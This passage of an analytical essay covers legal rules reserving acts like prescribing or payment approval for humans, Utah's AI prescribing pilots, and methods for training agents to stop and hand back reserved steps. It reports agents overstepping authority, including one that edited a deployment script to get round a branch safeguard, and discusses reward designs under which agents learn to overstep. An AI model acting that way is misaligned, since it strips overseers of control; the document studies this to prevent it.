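4. While the details are still on the screen, next to a statement that she is "legally signing", she proves her identity with two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; a biometric, such as a fingerprint; and a device separate from the computer. This counts as her signature.
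5. The software records the signature and sends the prescription to the pharmacy.

A prescriber of controlled substances can sign several prescriptions at once only if they are for the same patient and she has marked each one. She may not let anyone else use her password or device, and she can lose her registration to prescribe these drugs if she fails to secure them. According to FindLaw's *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription*, nobody may transmit a prescription that lacks the prescriber's signature.

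These rules date from 2010, and the signing procedure doesn't mention AI. It's unclear whether software could count as staff when it fills in the form. But if an agent used the practitioner's password and device to complete the sign-in itself, she wouldn't have signed anything. The procedure reserves the means of signing for the practitioner and identifies her as the person responsible, including for errors in what the nurse entered. She could still sign without reading the details, even if the procedure keeps them on her screen.

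The US Patent and Trademark Office has a similar rule for patent filings. USPTO (2024) set out when it would accept signatures made with commercial signing software, but the named signer must still insert or generate the signature personally rather than have an assistant do it. Three weeks later, the office published its *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024). Demers, Levi and Williams (2024) point out in *USPTO Provides Guidance on Using AI-Based Tools* that the office made no new rules because it considered the existing ones sufficient.

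BakerHostetler's *Key Points from the USPTO's New Guidance on AI Use* explains that the signature requirement in those existing rules reinforces practitioners' other duties, such as candor. Anyone who presents a paper to the USPTO certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, and under the guidance, simply relying on an AI tool's accuracy isn't a reasonable inquiry. Because the law treats performing the act and exercising judgment as separate obligations, an attorney who signs an AI-written application without reading it has performed the reserved act correctly but broken the duty of inquiry that goes with it.

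European payment law ties the person's act more closely to what it approves. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a bank normally has to authenticate a customer who pays online, again with two of the three kinds of proof. The technical standards also require dynamic linking, which means the bank must make the amount and the payee clear to the customer, and the resulting code works only for that amount and payee.

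Suppose an agent puts a €180 pair of shoes in a basket and the user approves the payment in her bank's app. If the agent has misread the price, the app still shows her the real amount. If a hijacked agent changes the payee afterward, the authentication code from her approval no longer works.

The standards also have exceptions that amount to pre-approval. The bank may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, until they add up to €100 or there have been five in a row. It may also skip authentication for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for payees on a list the customer has approved. An agent could therefore buy a €12 book without her, but it could buy the shoes only if the shop is on her list or another exception applies.

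Under the directive, if a customer disputes a payment, the bank's record that someone used her card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorized it.

### Oversight under European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI, and it doesn't require a person to perform anything. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

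- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

A company could meet these requirements with an approval prompt, a veto or a stop button, depending on the system. Having an employee click "Submit" wouldn't meet them if she couldn't tell when the system was wrong. The strictest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law requires these people only to confirm the identification and doesn't specify who acts on it.

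Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending regulation that, according to National Law Review, entered into force on July 27. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new schedule covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Medical devices are in the later group, so a surgical robot's maker has until 2028.

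Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

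A bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "Reject" on every loan application that a program scores badly. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So the law can treat a decision as automated even when a person performs the last step.

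California legislators have tried to protect the overseer's freedom to disagree. The bill AB 1979, as amended in July 2026, would require clinics to take reasonable steps so that licensed professionals can use independent judgment when software informs their care, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A bill that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) analyzed would ban retaliation against health workers both for overriding an AI tool and for following it. Such a ban matters because a nurse who expects to lose her job for overriding a tool may not do it.

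### Liability without review

The law can also make someone answer for an act they neither performed nor reviewed. In July 2024, the UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. If the parties haven't agreed on how to attribute the system's actions, those actions are attributed to whoever uses the system to carry them out.

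Suppose a restaurant's purchasing program orders 40 kg of flour every week. If it orders 60 kg one week and nobody checks the order, the restaurant still has to pay. If a fault makes the program order 4,000 kg, a provision on unexpected actions may protect the restaurant. The supplier can't rely on the order if the restaurant couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the restaurant didn't expect it. A supplier who has delivered 40 kg every week for a year should probably have called to confirm such a large order.

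In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered automated trades made at about 250 times the market price. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had led to purchases of Ether for customers' accounts from a trading program belonging to B2C2, a company that traded on the exchange. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, but a majority of the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, which always gave the same output for the same input. That test would be hard to apply to a language model that sets its own prices.

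Companies have occasionally tried to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, a California statute now bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

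A law can specify who must pay, and that person may be better able to pay than the employee who would have performed the step. The need for someone to pay is therefore not a reason to hand a step back.

### Utah releases a reserved act

Normally only licensed practitioners may prescribe, but Utah is testing whether AI can do it too. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time if the responsible agency agrees. The office's agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, lets the company's AI authorize renewals of existing prescriptions for common conditions. Patients pay $4 a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In fall 2026, a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

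Both pilots start with physician approval and gradually reduce it. The Doctronic figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and the Nolla figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
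|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients | A physician approves every prescription before it goes out, for 100 patients |
| 2 | A physician reviews every renewal afterward, for the next 1,000 patients | The AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its work daily, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review a sample each week |

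The state has since tightened Doctronic's first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. The same page describes stricter first-stage terms for pilots like Nolla's, in which two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it, such as pregnancy. But the later reviews are less frequent than in the table, weekly in the second stage and monthly in the third.

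In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill decision meets the standard of care. The state refused a day later because a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That answers the board's concern only for the first stage, since the pilot is intended to move beyond physician review of every renewal.

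The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months into the pilot, which was still in its first stage, there had been no serious safety incidents, and disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

The numbers in the stages support only modest conclusions. If 250 renewals contain no dangerous error, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, by the same rule that applies to an agent's clean test runs. For Nolla's first 100 patients, the figure is 3%. When physicians check 5% of renewals, they don't see 19 out of 20 bad ones.

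Agreement with physicians is also a weak test if they see the AI's answer first. Suppose the AI gets 10% of renewals wrong and the busy physicians reviewing them miss 60% of those errors. They would object to only 4% of the renewals, so the AI would score 96% and pass the 95% threshold. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but this would be much stronger evidence if they had chosen a treatment before seeing the AI's. During the first stage, Utah could require physicians to decide before seeing the AI's answer. It could also measure how often physicians make mistakes when they work without the AI.

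According to the office's FAQ, an overseeing physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription, patients keep all their legal remedies, companies must insure themselves against AI-related harm, and the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". But under Doctronic's agreement, the state won't enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider solely for being the "named prescriber" of the AI's renewals, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. In the later stages, the prescriber of record may therefore not learn of a patient until after the pharmacy has the order.

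Utah can waive only state rules that reserve a step for a human. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that state programs like Utah's can't waive federal requirements, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. Every Utah prescribing pilot so far has excluded controlled substances, so none of them tests the federal signature rule. The state is nevertheless expanding the program. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three pilots added in the fall could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

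### Must someone perform the act to answer for it?

Utah's arrangement keeps a person liable while a machine acts. Some people would object that this misses the moral point of having a doctor prescribe. Their argument might go like this:

1. When an act does serious harm, someone must be answerable for it, meaning that others can fairly ask her for her reasons and blame her if they were bad.
2. Only a person can be answerable.
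3. Performing an act makes the performer answerable for it.
4. So a person should perform any act that could do serious harm.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. They show that a person can become answerable for an act by performing it, but there may be other ways. A surgeon who starts a bone-milling robot on the wrong leg has to answer for it, although the robot did the cutting. The conclusion would follow only with the added premise that nobody is answerable when a machine acts.

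Andreas Matthias defended a version of that claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict or prevent. As these machines become more common, he argued, they will cause more harm for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible.

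Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could choose the wrong targets.
- The commanding officer sent the machine but didn't determine its choice of target.
- The machine itself can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense.

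Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because fighting a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

The obvious reply is that people can be held responsible for taking a risk. If a man lets an untrained dog loose in a playground, nobody would excuse him on the grounds that he couldn't predict which child it would bite. An officer who sends out a weapon she knows is unpredictable has made a similar choice. Sparrow considers this argument but finds it unfair to hold her responsible for what a truly autonomous machine decides.

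The disagreement is about what someone must answer for. There is usually no responsibility gap if it's enough to answer for the decision to use the machine, but there may be one if someone must answer for the particular killing. For an unpaid invoice or a lost file, answering for the decision seems enough. It's less clear that a dead soldier's family should accept "we knew it would sometimes do this" as the whole explanation.

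Even if the gap is real, having a person perform the act closes it only if she can foresee and control what she is doing. These are Matthias's two conditions, and they apply to her as much as to the programmer, so the third premise is doubtful.

### A soldier with one minute

Suppose a soldier is operating an air-defense system, and the program marks an approaching object as an enemy missile. He can't see the object, he has a minute to decide, and he has been trained to trust the classification. He fires and kills two allied pilots.

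In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the jet had not responded to the battery's identification signal. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The soldier performed the whole act himself, but if the pilots' families ask why he fired, he can only tell them that the computer showed a missile. If his orders let him wait for a second source, he might be responsible for firing without one. But waiting was also risky, because a real missile would have killed his unit.

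Now suppose he also has five minutes and a radio link to a controller who tracks allied flights. If he fires without calling, it is fair to blame him. He makes the same movement in both cases, so the movement can't be what makes him answerable. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes similarly argued in a 2016 briefing paper on autonomous weapons that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts him, without understanding the situation, isn't in control in any substantive sense.

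Requiring him to pull the trigger still has some value. The system can't fire by itself, so a fault can't launch every missile in the battery before anyone reacts. He might also have information the program lacks. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of five American missiles and reported it as a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with only five. Petrov's job was to report warnings, not to launch missiles, but his judgment mattered because he had his own reason to distrust the machine.

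Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more general test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They propose two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

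The air-defense system fails the tracking condition if it can't distinguish a friendly jet from a missile, because that distinction matters most to the people using it. The soldier doesn't satisfy the tracing condition because he doesn't know how the classification works, but an officer who set the criteria and knew their weaknesses might satisfy it.

Neither condition requires a person to perform the act. A bone-milling robot can meet both if it stays within the approved plan and the surgeon understands how it can fail. At least on this account, then, handing the act back to a person is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control.

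The conditions are hard to apply, however. The people behind a system may want different things. A company that sells prescription renewals wants to sell more of them, but the patient wants only the right ones, so a system that tracks the company's reasons wouldn't help her. Tracing can also lead to an engineer whom nobody affected by the system could find.

### The moral crumple zone

The soldier is an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, the public story focused on the operators' mistakes,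 although the systems had given them confusing information.

A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 partly fits the pattern. An Uber test car under automated control hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had earlier cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one.

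Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver, the only one to face criminal charges, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road, but Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly.

A company can create a crumple zone without intending to. Suppose it reserves the final click on every payment for a junior employee so that "a human is responsible". If she has to approve 400 payments in a morning and sees only the agent's summary of each, her review does little to improve accuracy, but the company can still blame her if a fraudulent invoice is paid.

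### What a signature shows

A signature is evidence of judgment if the signer would have refused when she had good reason to. For that, she needs:

1. evidence about the case that doesn't come only from the agent's recommendation
2. enough time and knowledge to assess it
3. freedom to refuse without being punished for it
4. a refusal that actually stops the act

If one doctor signs opioid prescriptions for 12 patients she has examined that day, and another signs 300 for patients she has never met, spending ten seconds on each, both may follow the signing procedure perfectly. But only the first doctor's signatures are good evidence that someone decided the patients should have the drug.

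When a signer hasn't exercised judgment, it matters whether she could have.

| Signer | What she could have done | What the signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who examined the patient | Refused or changed the drug | Her judgment |
| Patent attorney who signs an unread AI draft | Read it | Her neglect, for which it is fair to blame her |
| Named prescriber in the later stages of Utah's renewal pilot | Corrected the renewal afterward, if it was in her sample | Who oversees the program |
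| Soldier with one minute and no second source | Held fire blindly | Very little, though he may take the blame |

The attorney had the draft, the skill and presumably the time to check it. Requiring her signature gives her a reason to do so, because she knows she will answer for mistakes. Holding the soldier responsible can't make him more careful, because he has nothing further to check. It can only make him more reluctant to fire, which would be good if the classification is wrong but disastrous if it is right.

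If an organization wants a signature to show judgment, it has to give the signer her own evidence and enough time, and accept that she will sometimes refuse. If it only wants someone to compensate the people a system harms, that is legitimate, but it can accept liability and buy insurance in its own name without putting an employee's name on a decision she didn't make.

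## Training an agent to stop at the right step

Even after someone decides that a doctor should sign the prescription or that a user should type her own password, the agent has to learn to stop at that step. Agents are usually rewarded in training for finishing tasks, so they learn to carry on.

### When only finished tasks earn reward

Suppose a company trains an agent on practice tasks in a simulated office. A grading program gives the agent 1 point if it finishes the task and 0 if it doesn't. One task is to secure an email account. In some attempts, the agent chooses and submits a new password and gets 1 point. In others, it opens the password form and stops so the user can fill it in. The simulated office has no user, so the task stays unfinished and the agent gets 0, the same score as for giving up. Training makes the higher-scoring behavior more common, so the agent ends up typing the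 password every time.

Partial credit doesn't necessarily help. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, from the phone maker vivo, rewards a phone agent for each attempt as follows:

$$R=0.5\,\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}}+0.5\,\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}$$

A judging model determines how many sub-goals the task needs ($N_{\text{nec}}$) and how many the agent reached ($N_{\text{done}}$). *T* is the number of steps the agent took. Suppose buying headphones has five sub-goals, the last of which is paying, and takes ten steps. An agent that pays earns 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If it uses the tenth step to hand the payment to the user, it reaches only four sub-goals and earns 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. But if the judge's fifth sub-goal is "hand the payment to the user", the two rewards swap. So the agent can learn either behavior from the same formula, depending on how the judge lists the sub-goals. Vivo also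 uses a safety system that blocks actions involving money or private data while the agent practices on real phones.

Agents in use tend to keep going when they should stop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most misaligned behavior in coding to overeagerness to finish the task, combined with treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. In one simulated case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard permitted deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. An agent trained to finish tasks would be expected to act this way, but the case doesn't prove that the reward was the cause.

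Greater skill doesn't seem to fix this. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks that an agent can finish either within its authority or outside it. For example, an agent is allowed to read a developer forum to diagnose an error, but it could also post there under the user's name. Four models in various configurations overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Configurations that finished more tasks overstepped about as often as the others. The tasks came from situations known to lead agents to overstep, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

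### A fine for overstepping

The company could change the rewards. Let finishing the task earn 1 and a proper hand-back earn *b*. If the agent performs a reserved step itself, the grader catches it with probability *q* and deducts a fine *F*. Overstepping then earns 1 − *qF* on average, so the agent learns to stop only if

$$b>1-qF,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad F>\frac{1-b}{q}$$

With *b* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, the fine must exceed 0.8 for the agent to hand the step back. At a fine of 0.7, overstepping earns 0.65, so the agent keeps doing it, but a fine of 1 reduces that to 0.5 and the agent hands the step back.

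The penalty must increase quickly as the detection rate falls. Two rows of this table use detection rates from the automated checks on coding agents, assuming the same checks would grade the training.

| Chance of catching the agent (*q*) | Where the rate comes from | Fine needed when *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | Claude Code's check, planted dangerous commands | More than 0.45 |
| 50% | The example above | More than 0.8 |
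| 7% | Codex's check, out-of-scope actions after a vague request | More than 5.7 |
| 1% | A grader that inspects one run in a hundred | More than 40 |

The company could also cancel the reward for finishing whenever the grader catches an overstep. With *q* = 0.5, overstepping would then earn 0.5 even without a fine, which is less than 0.6.

Raising *b* to 1 would be a gentler way to keep the agent from gaining by overstepping, but it works only if the grader can tell which hand-backs were necessary. Often the grader can't, and may give *b* for all of them. An agent could then earn as much by handing back a harmless search for flights as by doing the search. Because searching takes work and sometimes fails, the agent would learn to hand back everything if *b* were 1 or above. A company that rewards every hand-back therefore has to keep *b* below 1.

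Even 0.6 may be too high. If the agent finishes a certain kind of task 50% of the time, trying earns 0.5 on average and handing back earns 0.6, so it stops trying. Handing back might be sensible for a payment, but a failed flight search does no harm. If the grader has a list of reserved steps, it can give *b* only for handing back those steps, which allows a much higher *b*.

A larger fine causes a similar problem if the grader sometimes fines ordinary steps by mistake. Suppose it does so 10% of the time. Doing an ordinary step then earns 1 − 0.1*F*, which is less than 0.6 once the fine exceeds 4. If the grader also has a 50% chance of catching real oversteps, only fines between 0.8 and 4 teach the agent to hand back reserved steps and do the others. If it fined ordinary steps as often as reserved ones, no fine would work. The automated checks that Yang and colleagues tested on vague requests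 seemed to come close to this, so they would make poor graders.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses at each point whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The researchers trained a language model in both roles on 114 simulated tool-use tasks and tested it on 30 others. One request, to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange, didn't specify the amount or whether to buy or sell. The best strategy was to ask at risky points and act at safe ones, and both always asking and never asking did worse.

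A penalty for overstepping can teach an agent only if the agent sometimes oversteps during training. This is harmless in a simulated bank but can do damage in a real one, and vivo trains its agents on phones with signed-in accounts. Vivo's safety system prevents the damage, but it also means that the training doesn't include what happens after a real payment.

### Learning to defer

Researchers asked when a program should pass a decision to a person long before agents could make purchases. Chow's 1970 rule assigned a fixed penalty to each item the program declined to classify. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) instead trained a classifier to take account of the person who would receive the case, including her mistakes and biases, a method they called learning to defer.

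Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, minimize this loss:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(h(x),y\big)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]+\ell_{\text{exp}}(x,y,m)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\Big]$$

*x* is the case, *y* the correct answer, *h*(*x*) the program's answer and *m* the person's. The deferral rule *r*(*x*) is 0 if the program answers and 1 if it defers to the person. The first term is the loss from the program's mistakes on the cases it answers. The second is the loss from deferring, which can include the person's mistakes and the time she spends.

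Suppose a program reads medical scans. A mistake costs 1, and a doctor's time costs 0.05 per scan.

| Type of scan | Program's error rate | Doctor's error rate | Cost if the program answers | Cost if it defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 5% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Blurred | 20% | 8% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The program should read the clear scans and defer the blurred ones. The same comparison determines whether an agent should hand back a difficult invoice.

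In practice, the program has to learn which scans are which. The loss above is hard to minimize directly because a tiny change in the program can flip a case from one term to the other. As *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains, these methods therefore minimize a substitute, called a surrogate loss. In its simplest form, Mozannar and Sontag's version adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and minimizes

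$$-\log p_y(x)-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

where *p* is the probability that the program gives to each answer. The first term rewards it for favoring the correct answer. The second applies only where the doctor was right, and rewards it for favoring "defer". After enough examples, "defer" should have the highest probability on scans that doctors read better than the program does.

Their method learns from a fixed collection of cases with known answers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adapts the idea to a language model already in use. The method learns how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, using human feedback that arrives late and only on some cases. Experts can handle a limited number of cases, so the penalty for deferring depends on how busy they are. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) has a model estimate, at each point in its work, whether it will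 eventually succeed. The model then either continues or passes the task to a stronger model, so the handoff need not involve a person.

### Taking over a robot

In learning to defer, the person usually makes a judgment, such as naming a disease. Robots can hand over physical control. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), Hoque and colleagues designed a robot that learns from human demonstrations and requests help within a limited budget. It works roughly like this:

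1. A person demonstrates the task, and several versions of the robot's control program learn from the recordings.
2. If the versions disagree about what to do next, the situation is probably unfamiliar. A separate program estimates the risk that the robot will fail from here.
3. The robot asks for help when either the unfamiliarity or the risk exceeds a threshold.
4. The person takes control until the robot is in a safer and more familiar situation.
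5. The robot learns from what she did.

The robot sets its thresholds according to how often a supervisor can respond. If the supervisor can respond at only 1% of moments, the robot sets them so that about 1% of its recent situations would have triggered a request. One person can then look after several robots without watching each one.

This method is much closer to a hand-back than answering a question is, but its last stage, training on the human's actions, is wrong for a reserved step. Suppose a software agent hands back a password change and records how the user completes the form. If her actions become training examples, the agent learns to complete the form itself and stops asking. That is the purpose of the method when the step is a difficult grasp, but with a password change it would train the agent to overstep. The company would therefore have to exclude reserved steps from the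 demonstrations, which it should do anyway to keep passwords out of its training data.

### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot has to decide how probable an action must be to count as a serious option.

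KnowNo sets this threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works from past cases:

1. Researchers collect *n* practice tasks and the correct action for each.
2. They score each task as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. They choose an acceptable miss rate ε and take the score at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting up from the lowest.
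4. On a new task, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.
5. If one action remains, the robot performs it. If several remain, it asks the user to choose.

With 99 practice tasks and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold comes from the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.3. It keeps both actions and asks a human when the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, but goes ahead with the plastic bowl when the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.1.

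The candidate actions the robot keeps include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. This guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the practice ones, so it wouldn't cover an agent reading a web page designed to mislead it. After the user chooses the plastic bowl, the robot still puts it in the microwave, so her choice is a kind of informed approval rather than a hand-back.

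### Steps the agent would get right

Each of these methods responds to signs that the program may be wrong.

| Method | What makes the program stop | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | The person's expected loss is lower | Decides the case |
| ThriftyDAgger | The situation looks unfamiliar or risky | Controls the robot |
| KnowNo | Several actions remain plausible | Chooses an action for the robot to perform |

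Suppose an agent has completed thousands of practice password changes without an error. Learning to defer would leave the step with the agent, because a person makes more typing mistakes. ThriftyDAgger would classify the form as familiar and the risk of failure as low. KnowNo would identify only one plausible action, entering a new password and submitting it. In all three cases the agent would go ahead and end up holding the password, and it would stop less often as it got better at the form.

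A company can represent reserved steps in learning to defer by adding a large penalty to the loss whenever the agent performs one. But somebody has to decide which steps get that penalty, and they can't learn from a record of errors that a doctor must sign an opioid prescription. The agent can still learn to recognize reserved steps on the screen, such as entering a password in a form labeled "Update your sign-in details".

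Uncertainty is useful for that narrower question. An agent could apply KnowNo's method to whether the next click completes a password change, and it should hand back the step if "yes" and "no" both remain plausible. The rule already makes the agent stop when the click clearly completes the change, and this check also makes it stop when it may have misread the page.

A rule that reserves a step for a human must also hold when people are busy. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a long queue raises the penalty for sending the expert another case, so the language model may answer more cases alone. That makes sense for customer questions, but an agent has to leave a prescription unsigned until the doctor is free.

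### Examples of stopping

Another approach is to train the agent on many tasks that end at the right step. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft did this for a small model that operates a browser. The paper defines a critical point as a binding transaction or agreement that needs the user's permission to use personal information, to communicate as a person would, or to do something hard to reverse. In a flight booking, for example, the critical point comes after the agent has found the flight and before it buys anything.

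Microsoft had two other agents produce the examples. One browsed the web, while the other supervised it and recorded at every step whether it had reached a critical point. Their rules solve part of the reward problem:

- If the browsing agent stopped at a critical point, the attempt went on to the programs that judge success.
- If it stopped before finishing and away from a critical point, the supervising agent rolled back the stop and made it continue.
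- If it tried to continue past a critical point, the system disabled every action except stopping.

A stop could therefore count as success only if the agent needed to stop at that step. In the last case, the browsing agent also had to explain in writing why it couldn't continue. Awadallah and colleagues say this explanation helps the trained model generalize to new critical points. The model learned to stop and return control to the user from the final collection of 145,603 attempts.

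The examples have gaps. The agents never crossed a critical point without a simulated user's reply, so Awadallah and colleagues warn that the model may behave unexpectedly beyond one. None of the 28% of tasks that came from selected websites required a login, though many reserved steps occur behind one. A language model decided what counted as a critical point, so Fara-7B could also learn that model's mistakes.

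The later model *Fara-1.5* (2026) stops when it lacks information, when the task is ambiguous, or before an irreversible action that the user hasn't authorized. The user can therefore approve an irreversible action in advance. But the list mixes stops caused by uncertainty with stops caused by missing authorization.

Vivo's phone agent has separate actions for asking a question and handing over control. It can use "clarify" to ask a question when an instruction has several meanings, and then continue. The "call_user" action stops at the critical screen and gives the user control, along with the information she needs. It is for consequences that the model is "not entitled to accept" on her behalf, such as a payment or a deletion. The model learns to produce both actions early in training, and later learns from checked examples when to use each one. *InquireMobile* (2025) also trains a phone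 agent on examples before using reinforcement learning. It mixes in 3,000 ordinary tasks that need no help from the user, to help the agent keep its general skills while learning to ask.

Giving the agent a separate action for handing a step back to the user makes training and enforcement easier. The grader can check whether the agent took this action before a payment, without interpreting a vague message such as "You may want to review this". When the agent takes the action, the application can also lock it out while the user has control.

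### Following a written policy

If a model learns where to stop from examples, its stopping points are fixed during training. But a hospital and an online shop reserve different steps for humans, and either may change its list later. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Astra to follow a confirmation policy given as written instructions. The policy specifies when the model should pause for the user's approval, such as before sending certain messages or making certain purchases. A company can change the policy without retraining the model.

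OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table shows the share of runs with a harmful or unauthorized result for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Result | Sol without the policy | Sol with it | Astra without the policy | Astra with it |
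|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The written policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so much of Astra's caution apparently comes from training. Astra had less room to improve, and the policy hardly changed its overall rate, but its unauthorized transactions still fell by more than a third. The slight rise in misdirected data is too small to mean much.

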